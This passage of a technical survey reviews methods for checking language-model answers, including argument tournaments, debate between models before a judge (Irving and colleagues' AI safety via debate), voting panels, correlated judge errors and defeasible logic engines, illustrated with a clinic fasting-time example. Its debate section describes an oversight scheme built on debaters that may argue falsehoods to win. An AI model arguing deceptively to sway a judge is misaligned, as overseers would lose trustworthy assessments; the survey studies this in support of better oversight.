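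The drawback is a heavy reliance on the judge. With one supporter, one attacker and a claim starting at 0.5, the winner's new score is never below 0.5 and the loser's is never above it, so a single comparison decides the verdict, whatever the base scores were. If the judge had preferred the general remark, the fasting claim would have risen to 0.70. The order of two texts can sway a model judge, so a builder should at least run each match in both orders.

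In the experiments of Wadhwa and colleagues, the tournament beat ArgLLM in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset when both used one supporter, one attacker and the same judge, Llama 3.3 70B. In many cases, the tournament also scored higher than the smaller model that wrote the arguments did when asked directly, but this comparison favors the tournament because its judge was a much larger model. When asked directly, Llama 3.3 70B scored 76.0% on the medical claims, 81.0% on the multi-fact claims and 81.6% on the misconceptions. No version of the tournament matched it on any of these sets, even when Llama 3.3 70B also wrote the arguments.

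Adding a second layer of arguments lowered the tournament's score sharply. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote and judged the arguments, the tournament scored 75.4% on the multi-fact claims with a single layer of two supporters and two attackers. With two layers, and one supporter and one attacker per statement, it scored 58.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. ArgLLM's score barely changed between the same two layouts, from 69.4% to 68.2%. The second layer adds matches whose results feed into the verdict, so anyone building a tournament would do better to add arguments to the first layer than to add a second layer.

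## Having models debate a claim before a judge

In a scored argument graph, an argument stays as the model wrote it, but in a debate another model instance can respond to it. Researchers use "debate" for two designs. In one, two debaters take opposite sides and try to convince a judge. In the other, panel members all look for the right answer, revise their answers after reading each other's, and vote.

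### Opposed debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and each is trained to win as often as possible.

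The design relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose one debater defends the 12-hour fast and the other replies that the leaflet says six hours. The first might object that the leaflet is out of date, and the second might point to last month's date at the bottom of the page. The judge can check the date without knowing anything about scans. A false answer should lose because it has a flaw somewhere that the opponent can show the judge.

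Irving and colleagues back this up with an analogy from complexity theory. They replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question $q$. The debater who speaks first can win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

The first debater can win if there is an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever the opponent replies, the first debater has an answer, and so on until the judge accepts. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks one side's argument can settle problems in the class NP.

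For example, in a debate about counting primes, one debater states how many primes lie below a very large number and how many fall in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points out which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For a number 100 binary digits long, this takes about 100 rounds.

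The theorem assumes perfect debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the honest side may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and they give protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. Checking a clinic's assistant is even further from the theory, because Irving and colleagues meant debate for training and saw no need to run it once the system was in use. Someone who prompts two ordinary models to argue about a finished reply has no assurance that either will debate well.

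Irving and colleagues' only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels chosen by the debaters. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel contained, and they stress that debate fails without a guarantee of this kind. With text, the equivalent is to make debaters quote the leaflet and have a program check that the quotation appears in it.

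### Panels that revise and vote

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the panel design in 2023. As Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) describe the procedure in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, each agent first answers alone. In each later round, it reads what all the others wrote in the previous round and keeps or revises its answer. The majority answer after the last round becomes the panel's answer. Du and colleagues reported better results than a single answer from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies.

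This design assumes that the members make different mistakes and that a correct argument persuades more members than an incorrect one. It doesn't require anyone to defend a falsehood. If members just drift towards whatever the others wrote, the average support for the right answer doesn't change, however many rounds they hold. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this neutral case from earlier theoretical work as the baseline that a useful debate has to beat.

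### What human judges gained

Early experiments with people had conflicting results. In 2022, researchers found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges answer questions about long stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used questions from the same collection and found that debate did help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites three explanations for the difference. The 2023 debates continued until the judge ended them, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not read the story at all, whereas the 2022 judges could read it for a limited time.

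Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is told to defend the wrong one half the time. This is a weak baseline, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often. A better test is to compare debate with a judge working alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, conclude from earlier studies that debate helps when debaters can see a text hidden from the judge, but doesn't consistently beat a judge answering directly when everyone has the same information. A clinic can give the judge its leaflet, but debate would have more to offer if the source were a 300-page hospital manual that no judge had time to read.

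Two later studies tested debate with people who start with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 went from 63.2% correct to 70.1% after a debate, and from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The judges were choosing between two statements, so even the improved 57.6% is not much better than guessing.

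An automated check has to run without a human judge, so the results for model judges matter more here, and they were mixed. When the models weren't prompted to adopt a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Three roles and six datasets

In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (August 2026), Ji tested a panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat instances on groundedness, the same task as comparing the assistant's reply with the clinic's leaflet. Each instance reads a claim and its evidence. The skeptic looks for contradictions and unsupported details, the advocate accepts paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checks that the evidence covers every name, quantity and part of the claim. Each gives a verdict alone, reads the others' arguments, and then gives a second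 verdict, for a total of six model calls per claim.

A fixed program combines the final verdicts. Apart from a shortcut for some early decisions, two matching verdicts determine the result. The skeptic has a veto only when there is no majority, for example when the three verdicts are "grounded", "not grounded" and an abstention.

Ji ran the panel on 1,950 items, half of them grounded, and tried all six speaking orders on each item. The label "not grounded" covers both contradicted and unsupported claims, so the claims about the 12-hour fast and the free parking would count as the same kind of fault. An abstention counts as an error. Ji compared the panel with a single verdict from GPT-5 mini.

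| Dataset | What it tests | GPT-5 mini | Panel | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Wikipedia claims with subtle edits | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 (4.5 to 12.4) |
| Composed | four claims joined, all must hold | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 (0.8 to 3.5) |
| RAGTruth | answers written from retrieved text | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (−0.2 to 4.2) |
| HaluEval | answers to questions | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) |
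| WiCE | Wikipedia claims with detailed evidence | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| SciFact | scientific claims | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 (−6.9 to −2.0) |

Of these differences, the gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact are clearly more than chance. The gain on Composed has little practical value because both GPT-5 mini and the panel flagged nearly everything, so both scored about 50%. Of the items whose four claims were all supported, GPT-5 mini accepted 0.2% and the panel accepted 3.8%.

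The comparison can't show what debate contributed, as Ji acknowledges, because the panel and the single judge use different models. GPT-5.5 Chat alone might have produced the 8.5-point gain on VitaminC. The panel also made six model calls while the single judge made one, so the extra computation could explain a gain even if both used the same model. Separating these effects from the effect of debate would take at least two more baselines: a single verdict from GPT-5.5 Chat, and a vote over six independent verdicts from it.

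Ji reports that against a stronger reasoning model, which scored 90.9% on VitaminC, the panel's 8.5-point lead on that dataset became a 1.3-point deficit. On RAGTruth, a 2.0-point lead became a 2.3-point deficit. These figures should be treated with some caution because they don't match the panel scores in the table, and Ji doesn't explain the discrepancy. Subtracting 90.9 from 85.3 gives a deficit of 5.6 points on VitaminC. On WiCE, where the reasoning model scored only 73.4%, the same calculation gives the panel a 7.5-point lead instead of the reported 2.3-point deficit. With either set of numbers, whether the panel scores higher depends on which single model it is compared with.

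### What changed inside the panel

The panel often reduced one kind of error while increasing another. On RAGTruth, its recall was 10.7 points higher than GPT-5 mini's, but its false alarm rate was also higher, at 23.1% compared with 16.3%. On VitaminC, its false alarm rate was 23.6%, compared with 41.6% for GPT-5 mini, and recall was almost unchanged. GPT-5 mini flagged too many sound claims on that dataset, so a more lenient panel looked better. Ji describes this as moving a threshold, which helps only if the original threshold was in the wrong place.

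Changing a verdict did not reliably correct it. Among labels that differed between GPT-5 mini and the panel, 54.3% ended up correct on RAGTruth, 50.2% on Composed and 29.6% on WiCE. It isn't clear what these percentages count. The RAGTruth figure is based on 3,792 changes, but 500 items in six orders give only 3,000 panel verdicts. If the WiCE figure described final verdicts, accuracy on WiCE would have fallen by about 37 points, but it fell by only two. The percentages suggest that many changes did harm, but they shouldn't be used in a cost estimate.

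Second-round arguments mostly repeated the first round. Ji measured how much each one differed in meaning from everything the panel had already written, on a scale where 0 is a repetition, and the median was 0.068. This measure could miss a short but decisive correction, since "the leaflet gives six hours" and "the leaflet gives 12 hours" are nearly identical in wording. One of Ji's smaller experiments suggests that reading the earlier arguments still helped. On WiCE, panels scored 83.6% when they saw the full history and 78.8% when they didn't. Because both used the same model, this is better evidence about the effect of exchanging arguments than the main comparison, though it covers only one dataset.

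The order of speaking changed accuracy by 1.6 to 4.0 points on five datasets and by 8.0 points on SciFact, where it ranged from 73.2% to 81.2%. Panels tended to lean towards the first speaker's side, which was "not grounded" when the skeptic began and "grounded" when the advocate did. A clinic that always used the same order would introduce one of these biases without noticing.

The panel's confidence was also a poor guide to whether its verdicts were right. Ji measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The panel's confidence scored 0.535 in the first round and 0.606 in the second. Verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, less often than those with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

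Better prompts fixed only part of the problem. Ji had a model study the panel's failures and rewrite the role prompts, then tested seven alternatives on 120 new items. The original prompts scored 53.3% and the best alternative 59.2%. The original panel had abstained on all seven items gained, so the new wording mainly made the panel commit to an answer. With seven alternatives to choose from, a gain of this size could be luck, although a second set of 120 items showed a similar gain.

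The panel got 49 of the 120 items wrong with every version of the prompts. In 40 of those, it rejected a claim that the evidence supported. None of the other six alternatives solved an item that the best one missed, so combining them would not have helped.

### Why shared errors limit a vote

Suppose three judges each get 20% of claims wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

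$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104$$

If three judges each err on 20% of claims, and do so independently, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 10.4%. If the judges always err on the same claims, the error rate stays at 20%. If they give one shared verdict on half of the claims and err independently on the other half, the majority is wrong 15.2% of the time.

A common way to express this is the effective number of votes,

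$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. With independent errors, this should have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set.

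The errors of Ji's three roles were even more closely correlated. On WiCE, the advocate's errors correlated at 0.93 with the domain expert's but only 0.29 with the skeptic's. Only the skeptic offered a different judgment, and the voting rule let the other two outvote it. Putting Ji's correlations into the formula gives the panel 1.1 to 1.4 effective votes, depending on the dataset, although it makes six model calls.

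Using models from different companies may not be enough to fix this. Mixing model families did help in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, where error correlations averaged 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found that the judges with the most similar errors on 300 AVeriTeC claims were the 27-billion-parameter Qwen and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, which come from different developers. Of the 124 claims that both got wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115. Both often answered "not enough information" where a smaller Qwen model reached a verdict. It is therefore safer to measure how often candidate judges err together on labelled claims than to assume that models from different developers make different mistakes.

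### Giving the debaters different evidence

Ji's panel could not find anything missing from its shared evidence. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the two debaters use different sources. One searches a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. Each retrieves three documents and writes a verdict with its reasons. In the next round, each reads the other's answer, can change its search query, and searches again.

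The debate ends early if the two models agree and their answers pass two tests. One is faithfulness, the share of statements in an answer that follow from the retrieved documents. The other measures whether the answer addresses the question. If the models still disagree after three rounds, a judge model decides based on a prompt that includes the full debate history and both sets of scores.

Jeong and colleagues tested this on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets. With GPT-4o mini, Tool-MAD averaged 71.0%, compared with 47.0% for the model alone and 68.0% for an earlier debate system that retrieves documents once at the start. A single agent that could search averaged 44.0%, which is worse than the model without search, so it wasn't a strong baseline. It also had access to one source instead of both and used far fewer model calls. None of the baselines was a single agent with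 both tools. Builders need that comparison because such an agent would be simpler to run.

A more informative comparison keeps the debate and changes only the tools.

| Tools | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither debater has a tool | 62.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| Both search Wikipedia | 67.5% | 60.5% | 68.5% | 56.5% |
| Both search the web | 67.0% | 60.5% | 68.5% | 55.5% |
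| One of each | 73.0% | 71.5% | 77.5% | 62.0% |

Debaters with different tools scored 5.5 to 11 points higher than the better of the two pairs that used the same tool. With 200 claims per dataset, the smaller gaps are uncertain, but different tools did better in all four comparisons. Letting the debaters rewrite their queries added at most 2.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a second source, and a single model that read both sets of documents might get much of it without any debate.

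In the clinic example, one debater could read the leaflet while the other searched the clinic's website, which might show that the scan now needs a longer fast. That would help to test whether the claim is true, but a test of whether the claim is grounded in the leaflet should not use the website.

### When the single model gets the same budget

Extra computation can also improve a single model's answers, and the simplest method is to ask the model several times and take the majority answer. Ferreira and colleagues compared this method with debate in 23 open models. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the vote used nine independent answers from the same model. On general knowledge questions, a single answer scored 69.9% on average, debate 76.5% and the vote 76.8%. On commonsense questions, the figures were 72.6%, 78.3% and 80.6%. Debate clearly beat a single answer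 but never clearly beat the vote, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens because the agents had to read each other's answers.

In the thesis *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) attributes such disappointing results to panels of identical, cooperative agents and reports significant gains with a diverse set of models. Ferreira and colleagues also tested diversity, using 80 teams of three different models each. Mixing models helped, but the debates scored about one point lower than votes over independent answers from the same teams.

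The test also had an error that could mislead anyone running a similar one. Debate transcripts grow every round, and some filled the model's context window, leaving no room for a final answer. The scoring program counted these empty answers as wrong. In one comparison, fixing this reduced debate's deficit from 1.8 points to almost nothing.

Those tasks had no source documents. Pavlíček and colleagues gave every method the same passages for each claim, which is closer to the clinic's situation. In their "Tribunal", an advocate quotes passages that support the claim and a challenger quotes passages against it, without seeing each other's work. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows, without knowing which side it was meant to help, and a program derives the verdict from the quotations that remain. Tribunal tests only part of the debate idea because the two sides never reply to each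 other.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, a single judge was right on 186 of the 300 claims. A vote over five runs of the judge, each with the passages in a different order, was right on 196. The Tribunal used about as many tokens as the vote but was right on only 164, mostly because it abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the single judge had right. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the single judge's answer elsewhere gave 195 right answers, one fewer than the vote.

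Unlike the vote, the Tribunal records the quotations behind each verdict, but those quotations may not support the verdict. In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages and left only passages from other claims. The Tribunal then rejected the claim that "being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", citing a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, and the auditor accepted it as refuting the claim.

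Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, compared panels of debaters with a single answer from the same model. On yes-or-no questions about contracts, with the relevant passages supplied, the single answer did better even though the panel used more computation. GPT-5 mini scored 83.4% alone and at most 80.6% in a panel of three. On multiple-choice questions, panels mostly did better. The debaters could write only five sentences per turn, which may have lowered their scores on the contract questions.

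Zhao and colleagues give the most favourable results for debate at a matched budget, and also a way to work out where a gain could come from. They start with the members' independent answers and sort the items into three groups. In the first, of size $H$, the majority is wrong but at least one member is right. In another, of size $N$, nobody is right. In the rest, of size $V$, the majority is right. If debate corrects a share $R$ of the first group and $I$ of the second, and spoils a share $L$ of the third, its gain over the vote is

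$$G = H R + N I - V L$$

Suppose a panel's vote is right on 85 of 100 claims, at least one member is right on another 10, and no member is right on the last 5. A debate that corrects 4 of the 10 recoverable claims but overturns 4 of the 85 correct verdicts gains nothing, even though it corrects 40% of the first group and overturns just under 5% of the second. Shared errors make a net gain harder because they leave fewer recoverable claims. Three judges with independent error rates of 20% leave 9.6% of claims recoverable, while three judges who always err together leave none.

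In their main comparison, ordinary debate between four agents averaged 74.8% with one small model and 60.1% with another, compared with 71.6% and 58.2% for voting over 20 independent answers. With the first model, 2.5 points of debate's 3.2-point lead came from a single subject with 60 questions, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, again with no documents to check answers against.

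Their experiments on the exchange itself are more convincing. They kept the candidate answers fixed and gave an agent another agent's reasoning with every mention of the answer removed. Correct reasoning moved the agent towards the right answer more than wrong reasoning of the same length did, in both models and both datasets tested. So models can respond to the content of an argument, not only to how many agents support an answer. Whether the exchange corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong depends on the model and the task. On one mathematics benchmark, debate lowered the panels' accuracy even though they still had recoverable answers.

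The next table compares how fair each study was to the single model.

| Study | Rival of the debate | Same model? | Same evidence? | Similar computation? | Debate's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji | one answer | no | yes | no | −4.4 to +8.5 points |
| Jeong and colleagues | one agent with one search tool | yes | no | no | +11 to +47.5 points |
| Bilgin and colleagues | one answer | yes | yes | no | behind on contracts, mostly ahead on multiple choice |
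| Ferreira and colleagues | vote over nine answers | yes | yes | same number of answers, more tokens | level on three tasks, −2.3 points on a fourth |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | vote over five answers | yes | yes | yes | −10.7 points alone, −0.3 combined with a judge |
| Zhao and colleagues | vote over 20 answers | yes | yes | yes | +3.2 and +1.9 points |

The largest gains from debate come from the least equal comparison. The closest evidence on checking claims against a fixed leaflet comes from Pavlíček and colleagues and from the contract questions, and the extra structure did not improve accuracy enough to justify it in either case. A clinic deciding how to use five model calls per claim should start with a vote, shuffling the documents between calls.

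### Debating only some of the claims

Most claims don't need a debate, and debating them can spoil correct verdicts. Bilgin and colleagues describe an earlier system called DOWN, which starts a debate only when the model is unsure of its first answer. Ji similarly used a small classifier to predict where more debate would do harm, based on the first verdict, its confidence and the amount of disagreement. On WiCE, sending only 5% of the items to debate turned a 1.95-point loss into a 0.58-point gain. Those items also moved from GPT-5 mini to the stronger GPT-5.5 Chat, so the gain may not be due to the debate. In a separate trial with 50 items per dataset, selective debate reduced token use by 24% to 45%, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

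Any such scheme needs a reliable sign of doubt, and models' stated confidence is a poor one (Ji's AUROC was 0.606). The probabilities a model assigns to its own words as it writes may work better. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) used them to predict which arguments another model would mark as seriously flawed, with an AUROC of 0.804 for the agent that proposes an answer but only 0.634 for the agent that criticises it. The task was essay scoring, and a model judged which arguments were flawed, so a clinic would have to repeat the test on its own claims.

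The clinic could use disagreement between judges as a simpler signal, asking three judges independently and holding a debate only if they split. Take the earlier case, in which each judge errs on 20% of claims and half of the claims get one shared verdict. Out of 100 claims, the judges would split on 24, and the majority would be wrong on about 5 of those. A perfect debate would fix all 5. On about 10 more claims, all three judges would agree on the wrong verdict, so no debate would start.

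## Testing an answer against rules that allow exceptions

In a debate, a model or a vote still decides who won. A logic engine can decide instead if someone first writes the relevant knowledge as rules. But much of what a clinic tells its patients has exceptions. A six-hour fast may suit most patients but be dangerous for one with diabetes, and the leaflet is a good guide until newer instructions replace it. Rules like these need a logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.

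### Strict and defeasible rules

A *strict rule* has no exceptions, so its conclusion holds whenever its conditions do. A *defeasible rule* holds unless there is a stronger reason against it. *Defeasible Logic Programming: An Argumentative Approach* (García and Simari, 2004) describes a programming language that uses both. Its examples include the strict rule "a dog is a mammal" and the defeasible rule "a mammal does not fly", to which bats are an exception.

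A program for the fasting claim could contain three rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{fast12} &\prec \mathit{procedure}\\
\mathit{fast6} &\prec \mathit{procedure},\ \mathit{leaflet6}\\
\sim\!\mathit{fast12} &\leftarrow \mathit{fast6}
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\prec$ marks a defeasible rule, $\leftarrow$ marks a strict one, and $\sim$ means "not". In words, procedures normally require a 12-hour fast, and procedures whose leaflet gives six hours normally require a six-hour fast. A procedure that requires six hours does not require 12. The program also needs the facts that the scan is a procedure and that its leaflet gives six hours.

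The engine chains rules together, starting from the facts. It derives a six-hour fast from the leaflet, then derives "not 12 hours" from the six-hour fast. In this language, an *argument* for a conclusion is a set of defeasible rules that, combined with the facts and strict rules, is enough to derive it. The set must not lead to a contradiction or include any rule the conclusion doesn't need. The program above yields one argument for the 12-hour fast and one against it.

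Without the strict rule, the engine would find no conflict and accept both fasting times. Translating the two times as "at least 6" and "at least 12" causes the same problem. García and Simari designed their engine to detect conflicts that appear only through strict rules, but someone still has to write those rules.

When two arguments conflict, the engine by default prefers the one that uses more specific information. In one of the paper's examples, birds usually fly, chickens usually don't, and scared chickens usually do. Tina is a scared chicken, so the engine concludes that she flies. For the same reason, the rule that mentions the leaflet takes priority over the general rule about procedures. Nobody has to rank the rules by hand, and a new exception only requires a new rule. The clinic could add a rule that the leaflet's fasting time does not normally apply to diabetic patients, and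 leave the other rules unchanged.

The engine answers a query with "yes", "no", "undecided" or "unknown". It returns "no" for the statement that the patient must fast for 12 hours. It returns "undecided" if the arguments on each side block each other, and "unknown" if the statement does not occur in the program, such as the one about free parking. These answers distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones.

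Only the defeasible rules may conflict. If the facts and strict rules contradicted each other, every statement would follow from them, so García and Simari require that part of the program to be consistent.

### Working out which arguments survive

Defeated arguments can become acceptable again if other arguments defeat their attackers, so the engine has to consider the whole graph. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. An argument *rebuts* another by concluding the opposite of one of its conclusions, including intermediate ones. It *undercuts* another by showing that one of its defeasible rules does not apply. An undercut always succeeds, but a rebuttal fails if the attacker is weaker than what it attacks, with each argument only as strong as its weakest rule.

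Consider three arguments about the fasting claim:

- **Overnight:** procedures normally need a 12-hour fast, so this scan does.
- **Leaflet:** the leaflet for this scan gives six hours, so it does not need 12.
- **Withdrawal:** the clinic has withdrawn the leaflet, so its fasting time no longer applies.

Overnight and Leaflet rebut each other. If the clinic ranks its leaflets above general rules, only Leaflet's attack succeeds. Withdrawal undercuts Leaflet.

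The engine then assigns *grounded labels*:

1. It accepts every argument that has no attackers, or whose attackers it has already rejected.
2. It rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. It repeats these steps until no label changes, and leaves the remaining arguments undecided.

| Arguments in the graph | Overnight | Leaflet | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight and Leaflet, with Leaflet ranked higher | rejected | accepted | |
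| The same, plus Withdrawal | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Overnight and Leaflet, ranked equally | undecided | undecided | |

With all three arguments, the engine first accepts Withdrawal because nothing attacks it. It then rejects Leaflet, which leaves Overnight without a surviving attacker, so it accepts the 12-hour fast. "Accepted" means only that no objection in the graph survives. The leaflet's withdrawal is not evidence for a 12-hour fast, and the new instructions might require eight hours.

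Grounded labels avoid the paraphrase problem that affects DF-QuAD and similar formulas. Five copies of Overnight would all lose to Leaflet, because the engine never adds up arguments. But a single invented argument can do more damage with grounded labels than with those formulas. If a model made up Withdrawal, the verdict would flip completely, however doubtful that argument looked.

### ValidArgLLM: comparing a model with its own rules

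Galitsky's *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* presents ValidArgLLM, a December 2025 system that combines a language model with defeasible logic programming. It is mainly meant for checking medical answers.

1. The model answers the user's question, for example with a diagnosis.
2. It translates background knowledge about diseases and symptoms into strict and defeasible rules.
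3. It translates the question and its own answer into logical facts.
4. An engine builds the arguments for and against the answer and works out which survive.
5. The system compares the engine's conclusion with the model's answer. If the arguments defeat the answer, the system flags it as a possible hallucination.

In the paper's example, one rule links gout to high uric acid and asymmetric joint inflammation. Another links immune arthritis to fever and symmetric inflammation, and a third gives immune arthritis priority when the patient has a fever. If the model's answer is "gout" but the engine derives "immune arthritis", the system flags the answer.

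The same example shows how easily a bad rule can end up in a program. One rule treats inflammation as asymmetric whenever the program has no record of symmetric inflammation, so a patient who never mentioned which joints hurt would count as having the asymmetric kind. Kekatos and colleagues warned about this confusion between missing evidence and negative evidence.

ValidArgLLM also uses a parser to separate each sentence's main point from its supporting remarks. Main points become strict rules or facts, and supporting remarks become defeasible ones. Each gets a weight that depends on how the two parts relate. For example, if the remark gives a cause, the main point gets 0.8 and the remark 0.2. For a contrast, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45.

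Galitsky tested the system on three sets of 1,000 question–answer pairs, one each from an existing test of common misconceptions, a collection of medical questions and a collection of everyday inferences. Galitsky added a randomly chosen detail that did not fit, such as an incompatible symptom, to half the pairs in each set, and the system had to find these hallucinations. The table gives F1 scores.

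| Set | GPT-5 alone | With ValidArgLLM | With sentence weights too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Medical | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Everyday inferences | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

A check that flagged every pair would score 0.67 on sets that are half faulty. GPT-5 scored below that on all three sets, and ValidArgLLM barely reached 0.67 on everyday inferences. Galitsky does not report precision and recall separately or describe the prompt used for GPT-5 alone, so it is hard to tell whether ValidArgLLM's apparently large gains over GPT-5 came from the logic or from a badly set up baseline. The sentence weights helped on two sets and slightly hurt on the third. Galitsky chose them by tuning the system's performance and does not mention using a separate set of claims for that.

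### Where the method can go wrong

Randomly injected details are probably easier to find than natural errors. A remark about a broken ankle stands out in a reply about a head scan, while "12 hours" in place of "six hours" looks normal. Galitsky puts the natural rate of hallucination in the original collections below 1%, so the tests contain few errors of the kind a clinic would need to catch.

A more basic problem is that the model under test also writes the rules. If it wrongly answers that a scan needs a 12-hour fast, it may also write a rule requiring that fast for every scan, and the engine will then reach the same answer. The comparison can expose contradictions between the rules and the answer, but not an error that appears in both. Taking the rules from the clinic's leaflet would help, though the model could still misread the leaflet in the same way when writing the rules and when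 answering.

Turning main points into strict rules makes this worse. Suppose the background text contains the sentence "The patient must fast for 12 hours, because some procedures need an overnight fast." Its main point, that the patient must fast for 12 hours, is false but becomes a strict rule. No defeasible argument from the leaflet can then defeat it, because an argument may not contradict the strict part of the program. If the leaflet's main point also becomes strict, the strict part contradicts itself, which violates García and Simari's condition.

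Exceptions are also easy to miss when the grammar makes them secondary to the main point. In "fast for six hours, unless you are diabetic", the main point is the six-hour fast and the exception is a supporting remark. One of Galitsky's examples is a patient who must take insulin twice daily if their blood glucose stays above a certain level. The paper's general principle is that a main point stands even without its supporting remark. Here the main point is the insulin, so applying the principle would remove the condition from the prescription.

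The published scoring formula can't be right as written either. It adds an argument's strength to its sentence weight, both between 0 and 1, and a claim counts as true if the sum is at least 0.5. With the earlier strength of 0.40 and a weight of 0.8, the fasting claim would score 1.20. Main points have weights from 0.55 to 0.85, so any of them would pass even if its strength were 0. The software presumably rescales the sum, but anyone rebuilding the system from the paper would have to guess how.

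ValidArgLLM confirms any answer that its arguments do not defeat. The claim about free parking would pass because the rules contain nothing against it. To catch unsupported claims, a clinic would need to require an undefeated argument for each one.

### Adding labels for time, source and probability

*A Discourse-based Tool Series for Logical Validation of LLMs* (Galitsky and Ilvovsky, 2026) extends the approach to several kinds of logic program, including probabilistic ones. *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, 2026) combines them in a single system. Each fact and rule carries a label that can record its time, source, probability and role in an argument. The engine makes several passes over the same program. For a rule that infection leads to a complication in patients with weak immune systems, one pass checks that the infection came before the complication,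 another looks for exceptions such as preventive treatment, and a third tests whether the conclusion is probable enough. In the clinic, a date on every rule could show that a leaflet was obsolete.

The results are difficult to interpret. Galitsky reports F1 scores of 0.85, 0.81 and 0.69 for the labelled system on the same three kinds of question. The text gives a hallucination rate of 2% and a defeat threshold of 0.9, compared with 50% and 0.5 in the earlier paper, yet five of the six scores for the older, argument-based method are identical in both papers. F1 should fall sharply when hallucinations become that rare, unless a check raises almost no false alarms, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The text and the table's headings are also inconsistent about which scores belong to the labelled system.

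A fourth set imitates real use more closely. It contains 1,200 synthetic descriptions of symptoms, written in the first person as a patient might, and Galitsky designed it to make hallucinations hard to detect. Vague descriptions are hard to turn into rules, and all the methods scored between 0.32 and 0.39. The best was a plain logic program without labels, arguments or sentence weights.

Galitsky also asked 12 specialists to judge 150 pairs each, before and after seeing the system's report. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 83%. Some of this gain could come from looking at each answer a second time, since no group took a second look without a report. The study doesn't show how often specialists abandoned a correct judgement because of a wrong report.

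### Letting verified facts attack the answer

One way to avoid relying on a model to check itself is to take the decisive arguments from another source. *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) uses *fact nodes*, which are statements that a user supplies in a file. A language model splits the text under test into statements, and a smaller model classifies whether each fact attacks each statement. Statements can never attack facts.

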